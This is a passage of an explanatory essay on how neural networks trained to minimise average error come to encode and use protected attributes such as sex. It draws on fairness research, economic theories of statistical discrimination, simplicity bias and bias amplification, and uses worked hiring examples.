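# How neural networks learn features that identify social groups, and how those features lead to discrimination

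## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Employers, banks and hospitals use neural networks to sort job applications, score borrowers and read medical scans. Some of these systems treat social groups unequally. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that law or ethics forbids or limits as a basis for unequal treatment. Developers rarely instruct a network to consider protected attributes. A common explanation for the unequal treatment is that training rewards accuracy on past cases. If telling men from women makes a network more accurate, it may learn to tell them apart and then treat them differently.

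Pandey, Rai and colleagues (2023) write in *GroupMixNorm Layer for Learning Fair Models* that deep networks "often tend to learn group-specific characteristics" because these make it easier to do well at the task, and that discrimination often follows as a side effect. They give the example of a recruitment tool that learns features based on the applicant's gender and so disadvantages the under-represented group, much as Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool did.

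Pandey and colleagues assume this claim without testing it. They credit it to "recent research" but cite none, then propose a remedy, a network layer that blends the groups' statistics during training. Some of their measurements are still relevant to the claim. When they plotted the internal features of an ordinary network that predicts income from census data, men and women fell in visibly different regions. They also trained two simple classifiers on those features, one to predict income and one to predict gender, and compared their weights. The cosine similarity (0 for unrelated directions, 1 for identical ones) was 0.205 in the ordinary network and 0.06 with their layer. So the ordinary network's features contained information about gender, which overlapped somewhat with information about income. These measurements don't show whether the network learned gender because it lowered its error,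 or whether the gender information changed anybody's prediction. The layer also narrowed the gaps in outcomes between groups, which is consistent with the claim, but it changes the whole representation and could have narrowed the gaps for other reasons.

*Fairness in Deep Learning*, a survey by Du, Yang and colleagues (2019), uses the term "discrimination via representation" for the claim that a network that has learned group membership "will make decisions based on" it. The survey's example is a network that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, where even eye specialists see no clue. The word "will" implies that a network always uses group membership once it has learned it.

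### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. For example, a classifier that screens job applications takes an application, turned into numbers, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the applicant would do well. The employer invites everyone who scores above some cutoff. To train the classifier, developers need past applications, each with a recorded outcome called a label.

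A neural network has layers between its input and its output. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list on. Each of these internal lists is a representation of the applicant, and a feature is a pattern in it. Analysts chose the features by hand in older scoring systems, but a neural network learns them during training, and nobody has to name them or even know that they exist.

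Training needs a measure of error. In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a loss function gives the cost of each possible prediction for a given true outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes developers often take the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what really happened. If it gave 0.9 to an applicant who did do well, the loss is about 0.11. If it gave her 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. Training then adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to reduce the mean over all n examples:

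average loss = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) / n

The textbook name for this is empirical risk minimisation, and a plainer one is average-error training. The formula has no term for sex or race, and a loss of 1.61 counts the same whoever the applicant is. The network can therefore learn a feature that tracks sex if that feature lowers the average loss.

### Recognising a group and learning its pattern

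The phrase "group-specific feature" covers two different things, and the claim is hard to test until they are apart.

A group-identifying feature is a pattern in a network's representation that can be used to predict a person's group. To look for one, researchers freeze the trained network, run examples through it, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the group from the representation alone. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) applied this method to the last layer of image networks and recovered the protected attribute with up to 98% accuracy. The networks had been trained with a penalty for selecting the groups at different rates, and on almost all tasks a stronger penalty made the group easier to predict. Being able to predict the group from the representation therefore does not prove that a network selects groups at different rates.

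A group-specific pattern is a relation between input and outcome that holds in one group but not in another. Suppose a year's gap in a CV is correlated with poor job performance among men but not among women, because most of the women's gaps are parental leave. To predict performance well from the gap, a network has to combine it with evidence of the applicant's sex.

Either can occur without the other. A network may encode sex because more men do well in the records, even if CV gaps mean the same for everyone. Or it may learn the rule about gaps that holds for men, apply it to all applicants and never encode sex. Women with gaps then lose out because the network does not distinguish them from men. Du and colleagues classify this kind of harm separately, as "prediction quality disparity": if a model cannot fit every population at once, training on overall error makes it fit the majority.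 Removing information about sex might help in the first case, but it would not help the women with gaps in the second.

### Two meanings of "under-represented"

Pandey and colleagues say the harm falls on the "under-represented group", which could mean a group with few examples in the data or a group with few favourable outcomes.

In a training set of 900 men and 100 women where half of each group did well, sex does not predict who did well. It is a strong predictor in a set of 500 men and 500 women where 300 of the men and 100 of the women did well. Unless the data also contain group-specific patterns, recognising women lowers the average error only in the second set. In the first, the danger is that, with so few women, the network learns too little about them to judge them well.

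Machine-learning researchers have names for both. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), "attribute imbalance" means that people with some attribute are rare in the training data, whether or not the attribute predicts the label. "Spurious correlation" means that the attribute partly predicts the label without being a cause of it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make the separation formal. They divide an input x into core features c, which bear on the label y, and attributes a, such as sex, and rewrite the prediction with Bayes' theorem:

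P(y | x) = (P(c | y) / P(c)) × (P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)) × P(y)

The middle factor compares how common the attribute is among people with outcome y and among everyone with the same core features. If it equals 1, the attribute adds nothing to what the core features already give. In a spurious correlation it is far above 1 in the training data but not where the model is meant to work, so the attribute is a shortcut: it predicts the label in training and fails later. (A difference in outcomes that persists in the world is not spurious in this sense, however unjust its origin, and a network that relies on it will go on being rewarded with lower error.)

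Yang and colleagues class CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as having a spurious correlation but no attribute imbalance. Each attribute value is common enough on its own, but the rarest combination of attribute and label accounts for only 1,387 of 162,770 training images. MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, has attribute imbalance but no spurious correlation.

Women can be a small share of high earners in a dataset because it includes few women or because few of the women in it have high incomes. In the census data that Pandey and colleagues use, 24% of people have high incomes, and women are 15.13% of high earners. That figure would be the same if women were 15.13% of the dataset and were as likely as men to have high incomes, or if women were half the dataset and had a 7% chance of a high income, compared with 41% for men.

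### Measuring unequal treatment

Four measures recur in this literature. The invented applicants below show how they differ. "Qualified" means that the recorded outcome was favourable.

| | Applicants | Qualified | Qualified and selected | Unqualified | Unqualified and selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 | 48 | 40 | 12 |
| Women | 50 | 20 | 12 | 30 | 3 |

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in each group. Here the employer selects 60 of 100 men (60%) and 15 of 50 women (30%), a gap of 30 percentage points.

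*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two alternatives that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires the same share of qualified people in each group to succeed. In the table, 80% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women succeed, a gap of 20 percentage points. Equalized odds also requires equal success rates among the unqualified, which are 30% for men and 10% for women in the table, another gap of 20 points. Pandey and colleagues add the two gaps to get 40 points.

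The four-fifths rule comes from US employment guidelines. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, generally regards a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate is half the men's, so it is well below the 80% threshold. The rule is a rough screen, since a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers.

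The rule's legal basis has weakened. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC's agenda projected that it would take final action in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, effective January 2027, though National Law Review noted that no final rule had appeared at the time of writing. Employers would still face the underlying liability after a rescission, according to Daily Report's legal analysis *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). The 80% figure is also used outside the law, and Du and colleagues give it as the usual threshold for demographic parity.

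The measures can disagree. A perfect classifier would select only the 60 qualified men and the 20 qualified women. It satisfies equalized odds, but its selection rates are 60% and 40%, so it violates demographic parity and fails the four-fifths rule. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can rule out a perfect classifier. They also object that an employer can reach parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. If this employer still selected the 60 qualified men but drew 30 of the 50 women by lot, both rates would be 60%, but on average only 12 of the 20 qualified women would be selected, along with 18 unqualified ones. Hardt and colleagues warn that this difference in care can arise naturally when a group has little or no training data.

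Their own measures also have a weakness, because they treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Suppose managers gave poor reviews to women who did good work. The table would list those women as unqualified, and a network that rejected them would look fair by equal opportunity. This is label bias, where recorded outcomes are systematically wrong or unfair for one group. Demographic parity ignores the labels, and Du and colleagues recommend it for fields such as employment and credit, where reliable labels may not exist.

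None of the four measures shows how a gap arose. Hardt and colleagues call their measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the predictions, the outcomes and the protected attribute. They prove that such measures cannot distinguish some situations that differ in how those three depend on one another. The 20-point gap among qualified applicants could come either from a network that detects which applicants are women and lowers their scores, or from one that learned the men's rule about CV gaps and does not represent sex at all.

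### The four links

For the explanation that Pandey and colleagues give to be right in a particular case, four things have to be true:

1. The input reveals the person's group.
2. Knowing the group lowers average error.
3. Training, for that reason, makes the network encode the group.
4. The network uses what it has encoded in a way that harms the group.

Inputs vary in how much they reveal about a person's group. Subgroup separability measures this as the accuracy with which the group can be predicted from the input. Deleting the column marked "sex" seldom reduces that accuracy to chance, because other features also reveal the attribute. Hardt and colleagues call these features "redundant encodings", and Du and colleagues list postcodes, surnames and ordinary words in a text as examples.

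How much group membership improves a network's predictions depends on the labels and on what else the input contains. In the example of 900 men and 100 women with equal success rates, it may not improve them at all.

A probe can show that a network encodes the group, but not why. A network that reads chest X-rays might encode sex only because body shape affects how everything else in the image looks, and it might do so even if men and women had the disease equally often. To establish that a network encodes the group because the group predicts the label, researchers have to vary how well the group predicts the label and check whether the encoding changes too.

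We also need to distinguish encoding group information from using it, which means that the information changes the output. A representation can contain a lot of information that the final layer mostly ignores. Du and colleagues describe a test that first finds the direction in the representation that corresponds to the protected attribute, then shifts examples along that direction to see whether the predictions change. If they do, we still need to check whether the change helps or hurts the group, because a network that recognises women could use that information to stop counting parental leave against them.

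## Why knowing a person's group can lower average error

Recognising a person's group lowers a network's average error only if the group provides information about the recorded outcome that the rest of the input lacks. This can happen whether recorded outcomes differ because one group has a higher risk of disease or because a manager unfairly gives women lower ratings.

### Separate rules and blended rules

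Write x for the input, y for the outcome and a for the group. The probability of an outcome given the input is a weighted average over the groups:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

Here p(y | x, a) is the probability of outcome y for a member of group a with input x, and p(a | x) is the probability that a person with input x belongs to group a. The equation is the law of total probability, so it holds for any data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) uses it to explain when a model can treat groups differently, and equates p(a | x) with subgroup separability.

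Suppose half of the job applicants with a year's gap in their CV are women, and that 50% of these women would do well in the job but only 30% of the men. If nothing in the application indicates sex, p(a | x) is 0.5 for both sexes, and the best prediction for every applicant with a gap is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40. If the application makes the applicant's sex 95% certain, the best predictions are 0.49 for a probable woman and 0.31 for a probable man. With complete certainty, they are 0.50 and 0.30.

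If an input reveals a person's group, the model can apply a separate rule to each group instead of one blended rule to everyone. The separate rules have a lower average error. For applicants with gaps, the average logarithmic loss is 0.673 under the blended rule and 0.652 under the separate ones.

A model also has to be able to apply different rules to men and women. In a neural network, one layer can detect the applicant's sex, and later layers can make the effect of a gap depend on it. A scoring formula that only adds up points could give all women a fixed bonus or penalty, but it couldn't count a gap against men alone.

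An employer who invites everyone above 0.45 would invite women with gaps under the separate rules but reject every applicant with a gap under the blended rule.

How much an input reveals about a person's group varies widely. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained classifiers to predict patients' sex, age, race or skin type from medical images, in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The lowest AUC was 0.642, for predicting sex from photographs of the retina, and the highest was 0.986, for predicting sex from chest X-rays. The AUC for predicting sex from photographs of skin was 0.723. For chest X-rays, the AUC was above 0.9 for every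 attribute they tested, including race.

These figures depend on the classifier as well as the images. The retina dataset was the smallest, and the survey by Du and colleagues cites a network that could predict sex from the retina, so 0.642 may understate how much such photographs reveal. Separability also affects who is harmed by wrong labels. When it is low, errors in one group's labels can affect predictions for everyone. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker tested this by deliberately mislabelling patients.

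### When group information is worthless

Separate rules lower the error only if the rules differ. Jones and Glocker express this by dividing the input into two parts. One part, x_Z, contains the features that the condition of interest produces, such as the signs of a disease in a scan. The other, x_A, contains the features that reveal the group. Group information is worthless for prediction when

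p(y | x_Z, x_A) = p(y | x_Z)

Once the relevant part, x_Z, is known, the outcome is independent of the group-revealing part, x_A. For a job application, x_Z might be skills and experience, and x_A a first name or membership of a women's chess club. If men and women with the same skills and experience have equally good records, the name does not improve a network's predictions. In this case, the middle factor of Yang and colleagues' formula equals 1.

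Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) call this the "no-bias" criterion in *No Fair Lunch*. They use "bias" in a purely statistical sense, so an ordinary biological difference can make data fail the criterion. A model trained on data that meets the criterion can still work badly for one group, for instance because that group has too few examples. They call this algorithmic bias, to distinguish it from dataset bias, which even a model with no errors on its training data would reproduce.

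### Three ways the condition fails

Jones, Castro and colleagues give three reasons the condition can fail: groups may differ in how a disease appears, how common it is, or how people label it. Their examples are medical, but each difference has a counterpart in hiring.

**Presentation.** The same underlying quality can look different in different groups. Suppose half of the men and half of the women would do well, and the records are accurate. Among women, CV gaps are equally common in those who would do well and those who wouldn't, at 25%. Among men, 15% of those who would do well have a gap, compared with 35% of those who wouldn't. At these rates, a woman with a gap has a 50% chance of doing well and a man with a gap has a 30% chance, as in the example above. An unbroken CV raises a man's chance to 57% but leaves a woman's at 50%. Using separate rules for men and women therefore helps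 women with gaps but ranks women without gaps below men without gaps.

Jones, Castro and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which looks different in men and women because their tissue density differs. Policy can also make a disease look different between groups. If one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, the same disease will look more advanced in that region's scans, and a network can lower its error by recognising the region from traces that the scanner leaves in the image.

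**Prevalence.** The outcome can be more common in one group. In the earlier set of 500 men and 500 women, 60% of the men and 20% of the women did well. Suppose an application has qualities that are three times as common among people who do well as among those who don't, for men and women alike. By Bayes' theorem, those qualities triple the applicant's odds of doing well. A man's odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 82%, and a woman's rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. The application is equally strong evidence for both, so the probabilities differ only because the base rates do. If applications showed with certainty who would do well, the base rates would not matter.

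The base rates in the data may differ from those among all applicants. In a medical example from Jones, Castro and colleagues, a set of skin images includes only patients who can get to a dermatology clinic, and unequal access distorts how common disease appears in each racial group. An employer's records have the same problem because they cover only the people it hired. If the employer recruited experienced men through referrals and inexperienced women through a trainee scheme, its records would show a difference in success between men and women that might not exist among the people who apply next year.

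**Labelling.** People may record the same outcome differently for different groups. Suppose 60% of the men and 60% of the women did good work, but managers recorded two-thirds of the women's good work as poor. The records then show 60% success for men and 20% for women. Training counts errors against these records, so a network that recognises women and lowers their scores will make fewer errors because it predicts the managers' records better. In a medical example, a language model labelled a set of chest X-rays from radiologists' written reports and made more mistakes with Spanish reports than with English ones.

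The prevalence and labelling examples have the same overall success rates, and in both, a network that learns sex from the records gets a lower average error. Jones, Castro and colleagues stress that every dataset has opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well. To tell whether women did worse work or were reviewed more harshly, the employer needs evidence from outside the records, such as a second assessment by reviewers who don't know whose work they are judging.

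### Equal noise and unequal errors

Of the reasons that knowing a person's group can lower average error, only labelling differences require faulty labels. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that groups can have unequal errors even with accurate labels, unlimited data, and the same relation between true qualities and outcome in both groups. If the groups' average qualities differ, random noise in measuring those qualities is enough to cause unequal errors, even when the amount of noise is the same for everyone.

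Suppose an employer uses a test to predict applicants' quality. The applicants come from two groups of equal size. Average quality is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and the variance within each group is 1. Each applicant's score is their quality plus random noise, also with a variance of 1, so the test is equally unreliable for everyone.

Because a high score is partly luck, the best prediction lies somewhere between the score and the average. If the employer ignores the group, the relevant average is 0.5, for all applicants together. The variance of quality among them is 1.25, made up of 1 within the groups and 0.25 from the difference between their averages. The best linear rule is

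predicted quality = 0.5 + (1.25 / 2.25) × (score − 0.5)

and its mean squared error is 1.25 / 2.25, or about 0.556. (A curved rule gains almost nothing here.) If the employer uses the group, the prediction lies halfway between the score and the group's own average, and the mean squared error falls to 0.5.

| | Ignoring the group | Using the group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.556 | 0.500 |
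| Average prediction for group A | 0.22 too high | correct |
| Average prediction for group B | 0.22 too low | correct |
| Prediction for an A applicant who scores 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Prediction for a B applicant who scores 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Khani and Liang's formulas describe the trade-off between two kinds of unfairness. If the rule ignores the group, the groups' average errors differ by 0.44. Using the group makes the rule more accurate and removes that difference, but it also makes the predictions for an A applicant and a B applicant with the same true quality differ by 0.5 on average.

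The more accurate rule also widens the gap between the two groups' invitation rates. Suppose the employer invites everyone with a predicted quality of at least 0.75. If it ignores the group, an applicant needs a score of 0.95, which 25% of group A and 51% of group B reach. If it uses the group, A applicants need 1.5 and B applicants only 0.5, so it invites 14% of group A and 64% of group B. Both rules fail the four-fifths test, but the more accurate one fails it by more.

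The error from ignoring a person's group also depends on the groups' sizes. When A and B are equal in size, both have a mean squared error of 0.556. If B made up only 20% of the applicants, the best linear rule that ignores the group would fit A more closely than B. The mean squared error would be about 0.51 for A and 0.64 for B, even though B's test scores are exactly as reliable as A's. Using the group would lower both errors to 0.5.

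Giving each applicant a second test would help, but testing more applicants would not, because the problem is how little the employer knows about each one. If the employer averaged two independent tests, the noise variance would halve, and knowing the group would cut the mean squared error only from 0.357 to 0.333. The difference between the estimates for equally good A and B applicants would shrink from 0.5 to 0.33. The group's usefulness therefore depends partly on how much the employer spends on learning about individuals.

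Khani and Liang checked the pattern on real data about crime in US communities, law students' grades and secondary-school students' grades. They added noise to the features, or removed features one at a time, which has nearly the same effect as adding a lot of noise. Male and female law students had almost identical average grades, and noise did not cause systematic over- or underestimation of either sex. In the other comparisons, the group averages differed, noise did cause such errors, and models that could use group membership gave it more weight as the noise increased. These models were linear regressions, so the exact formulas don't carry over to neural networks, but the underlying reason does. When inputs are noisy, the best possible prediction depends on how the true qualities are distributed among the people being judged, and that distribution can differ by group.

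### The economists' version

Economists studied this calculation long before anyone applied it to machine learning. They call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker uses an observable trait as a stand-in for something relevant that is harder to observe. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972), the employers don't dislike hiring Black or female workers and only want to maximise profit. Phelps compares them to a traveller in an unfamiliar town who always eats outside the hotel. The hotel's food will sometimes be better, but the rule makes sense if hotel restaurants are usually worse and checking each one is too much trouble.

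Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, put his model in a simple form:

predicted quality = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × individual score

Here γ is the test's reliability, the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores. It is 0.5 in the example above. As γ falls, the employer judges applicants less by their own scores and more by their group.

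Knowing a person's group can lower average error even when the groups have the same average quality. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe such a case, in which the test is less reliable for one group. Suppose both groups have an average quality of 0 and a variance of 1, but the noise in the test scores has a variance of 1 for group W and 3 for group B. A score of 2 then predicts a quality of 1 for a W applicant but only 0.5 for a B applicant. A score of −2 predicts −1 for W and −0.5 for B, so B applicants have the advantage at low scores.

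People disagree about whether this counts as discrimination. Aigner and Cain argued that it doesn't, at least in the economic sense, if employers pay each worker according to their predicted productivity, because the gains and losses cancel out and the two groups earn the same on average. Aigner and Cain also doubted that such models explain most discrimination in the labour market.

Their argument is weaker for hiring than for wages. An employer with few vacancies hires only the highest-ranked applicants, and at that level nothing offsets the disadvantage to the group whose quality it measures less accurately. If the employer in the last example hires only applicants with a predicted quality above 1, it takes about 8% of W applicants and 2% of B applicants, even though the groups are equally good. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which the probability that every job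 goes to the better-measured group approaches 1 as the number of candidates per vacancy grows.

Phelps takes the differences between groups as given, but Kenneth Arrow, writing in the same period, showed how employers' expectations could create them. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) details a later model by Coate and Loury, in which workers from two identical groups decide whether to pay for training. Employers cannot observe the training directly and see only an imperfect sign of skill. If they expect few members of one group to have trained, they give less credit to a good sign from that group. Its members then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the expectation turns out to be correct. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which an employer believes that nobody in a group is skilled,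 so nobody in it has a reason to become skilled.

In Arrow's theory, the difference in skill between groups is real, so a network trained on employment records lowers its error by learning a person's group, even though every label is correct. But the difference exists only because employers expected it, and a network that keeps predicting it gives the next applicants the same reason not to learn those skills.

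### When using the group is defensible

Jones, Castro and colleagues want models to take some differences between groups into account. Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a network that predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans should use it. If age is hard to judge from the scan, they suggest that the network may need the patient's age as a separate input. Forcing the network to ignore age would make its predictions worse without removing any injustice.

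They suggest a rough test, which is to imagine using the model in an unbiased setting and ask whether group would still predict the outcome. Age would still predict Alzheimer's, but the link between race and skin disease that came from unequal access to clinics would disappear, so a model should not rely on it. They also recommend asking whether a known biological mechanism explains the difference and whether a medical ethicist would approve of using it.

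The test is harder to apply to hiring. Suppose one group performs worse on average because its members went to worse schools. The difference will persist among next year's applicants, so a model that uses it will remain accurate. Whether the difference would exist in an "unbiased setting" depends on whether we imagine the schools as they are or as they should be, which is a moral question we can't answer from data. Jones, Castro and colleagues acknowledge that every method for reducing bias rests on ethical assumptions of this kind.

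The examples also differ in who benefits. A patient usually benefits from a more accurate estimate of their own risk. In the test-score example, the employer benefits from the gain in accuracy, and a good applicant from group A is worse off as a result.

A model that uses the group is also slow to adapt. Khani and Liang considered what happens when a difference between groups disappears after training. If group A's average rose to 1, the rule that uses the group would still predict half a point less for an A applicant than for a B applicant with the same score. The rule that ignores the group would immediately give both applicants the same prediction. Retraining shrinks the penalty only gradually, as new data outweigh the old.

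Many people who accept that knowing a person's group can lower average error deny that this justifies discrimination. Phelps himself wrote that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical", and no less important for social policy to counter. The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) classes statistical profiling as one of four types of discrimination. The economist William Spriggs objected to the theory itself. According to Quartz, he saw the idea that bigoted beliefs can arise from observed differences between groups as an example of how racism enters modern economics.

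Onuchic discusses the related worry that the theory makes stereotyping look reasonable, and cites research by Tilcsik that supports this worry. She replies that calling the outcome efficient assumes the employer's way of learning about workers is fixed, when it is often a choice. In Arrow's theory the outcome is inefficient, because employers and workers would both be better off if more people got training.

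The use of race in medical assessment was disputed in the National Football League's concussion settlement, which let retired players claim compensation for dementia. Doctors had to estimate how far a player's mental abilities had fallen below what they would have been without the injuries. Race-normed scoring assumed a lower starting point for Black players, so a Black player appeared to have lost less than a white player with the same test result and found it harder to qualify. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, attacks the practice and reports that some doctors felt pressured by the settlement's administrators to use it. In October 2021 the parties filed a plan to remove race from the assessment.

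## How training favours easy features and the majority's patterns

A network starts training with random weights and learns features gradually. Even if an applicant's sex would help to predict the records, the network may learn this feature early, late or never, depending partly on how easy sex is to detect. Group size also matters, because a pattern that holds for 90% of applicants shapes the weights far more than one that holds for the other 10%.

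### A sum of pulls

Developers usually train networks by gradient descent. At each step, the program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the average loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Because the loss is an average over examples, the change in each weight is the average of the changes that the individual examples would produce. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

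In a simple scoring formula with the logarithmic loss, one example's pull on a weight is

pull = (y − p) × x

where y is the recorded outcome (1 or 0), p is the predicted probability, and x is the value of the feature that the weight multiplies. An example that the formula already predicts well hardly pulls at all, and features with large values get stronger pulls than features with small ones.

In the earlier records, 300 of the 500 men and 100 of the 500 women did well. Suppose the formula has two features, sex and skill. Sex is +1 for men and −1 for women. Skill predicts the outcome perfectly, but its values are small, +0.2 for people who did well and −0.2 for people who didn't. Before training, both weights are 0 and every prediction is 0.5. The mean pull is then 0.2 on the weight for sex and 0.1 on the weight for skill. The formula multiplies each weight by its feature, so sex starts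 to change the predictions ten times as fast as skill does. In the first steps, the score of a woman who would do well falls, even though her skill value correctly predicts that she would.

Predicting from sex alone gives the wrong answer for the 100 women who did well and the 200 men who didn't. As predictions for the other 700 people improve, their pull on the weights shrinks, and the errors for these 300 come to have the most influence on the weights. Those errors weaken the weight on sex and strengthen the weight on skill, so with enough training the formula relies mostly on skill.

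### Easy features come first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for an easy attribute to overtake the relevant feature early in training:

βˢ × (2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here βˢ is the strength of the attribute, βᶜ is the strength of the relevant feature, and α is the share of training examples in which the attribute points to the right label. In the hiring records α is 0.7, so the network learns sex first unless skill is at least 0.4 times as strong. During this phase, the expected loss for everyone whose sex points to the wrong label is above 0.69, the loss from guessing 50% every time.

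The proof assumes a very wide network whose weights barely change during training, so it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Fazla and Hashemi also trained an ordinary 50-layer image network to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs in which the background usually matched the bird. The network's response to the background alone settled much faster than its response to the bird alone.

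Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph made no difference, and larger networks relied on the digit too. This is probably because the digit always matched the class, so once a network had learned it, few errors remained to pull the network towards other features. A person's sex rarely predicts the correct answer so perfectly. The 2026 work also reports that networks can use the photograph if the top-ranked components of what they learn are treated as the most important features.

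More data can move a network from a shortcut to a more accurate rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to compressing a file, where the total length is that of the rule plus the corrections it needs. Suppose a rule based on sex takes 100 bits to describe and is right 70% of the time, while a rule based on skills takes 2,100 bits and is right 90% of the time. The corrections take about 0.88 bits per applicant under the first rule and 0.47 under the second, so the skills rule gives a shorter total after about 4,900 applicants. Marty and colleagues found that networks followed the same sequence as ideal compressors on a partly artificial benchmark. But if sex still improves predictions after skills are taken into account, this argument gives no reason to expect that more data will stop the network from using it.

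The training method also affects the order in which a network learns features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer method that learns features at more even rates, on recognising digits in images that also contain a misleading pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, which suggests that a preference for dominant features is harmful only when those features are misleading.

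### Measuring bias amplification

If a network learns sex before skill, its predictions may differ more between men and women than the records do. This is bias amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which deals with automated scoring of English-language learners, measures it by subtracting the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the model's predictions. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, use a measure that averages over every combination of group and outcome. With two groups and two outcomes, it simplifies to

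bias amplification = ½ × (gap in predicted rates − gap in recorded rates)

The recorded gap in the hiring example is 40 points. If a network predicts success for 75% of men and 10% of women, its predicted gap is 65 points and the amplification is 12.5 points. A score of zero means only that the network reproduces the recorded gap, including any part of it that came from managers marking women down unfairly.

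Hall and colleagues used artificial groups to control how strongly group predicted class. In their main experiments, they took CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, and randomly assigned half of the kinds to a positive class and half to a negative one. They formed two groups by inverting some of the images, a change that networks detect easily. To study training over time, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, and trained 50 networks for 500 epochs (passes through the data).

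The networks quickly became accurate on the common combinations, which were uninverted positive images and inverted negative images. On the rare combinations, accuracy was very low at first and rose gradually. Amplification was much stronger early in training than later. It fell as the networks got better at recognising the objects, then rose slightly near the end.

Hall and colleagues suspected that this happened because inversion was easier to recognise than the objects. To check, they swapped the roles, making inversion the class to predict and using the objects to define the groups. Early in training, the predictions were less biased than the data. In another experiment, they overlaid two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. Networks dampened the bias when the group image was faint and amplified it when the group image was clearly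 more visible than the class image.

These experiments come close to testing the third link in the explanation, because they vary how well group predicts the label. When group and class were unrelated, there was no amplification. However, Hall and colleagues measured the networks' predictions and did not probe their representations, so the results bear on how the networks used group information, not on how much of it they encoded.

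Small networks amplified bias more than medium-sized ones, presumably because they had room only for easy features, but amplification rose again in the largest networks. The most accurate setting did not have the least amplification, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may accept more bias than necessary.

The study covered only images with two classes and two artificial groups. Real groups vary in how easy they are to recognise. A network learning to find a subtle disease is more likely to learn to recognise a patient's sex before the disease if it is trained on chest X-rays than on photographs of the skin or retina, which show sex less clearly.

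### Many weak features

Many weak clues may also indicate a person's group. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient descent can give such clues too much weight when data are scarce.

In their simulations, half of the examples belonged to each class. Each class had one strong feature indicating it, but one class also had up to hundreds of weak ones. An ideal classifier would predict each class half the time. Classifiers trained by SGD put too much weight on the weak features and predicted the class they indicated too often. The error grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training data. The training method was at least partly responsible, since a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, had the same bias when trained by SGD but little when trained by a different method.

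Leino and colleagues found something similar in a deep network that predicted whether human raters had labelled a celebrity "attractive". It over-predicted one answer by 7.7 percentage points. When they kept only the most influential features in its last layers, the excess fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%.

Leino and colleagues use "bias amplification" differently from Hall and colleagues. They measure it by subtracting the true share of a class from the predicted share, without dividing people into groups. Their results make it plausible that a network would overweight many faint clues to an applicant's sex, but they did not test this.

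They also prove that maximising accuracy makes some over-prediction unavoidable. Suppose three-quarters of cases are positive and the only useful measurement differs between positive and negative cases by half a standard deviation on average. The most accurate classifier then classifies about 99% of cases as positive. The same reasoning applies within groups. If a model's only input is an applicant's sex, and it accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance of success, it will accept every man and no women in the hiring example. Its probabilities of 60% for men and 20% for women are correct, but its decisions amplify the gap by 30 points.

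### When one group outnumbers the other

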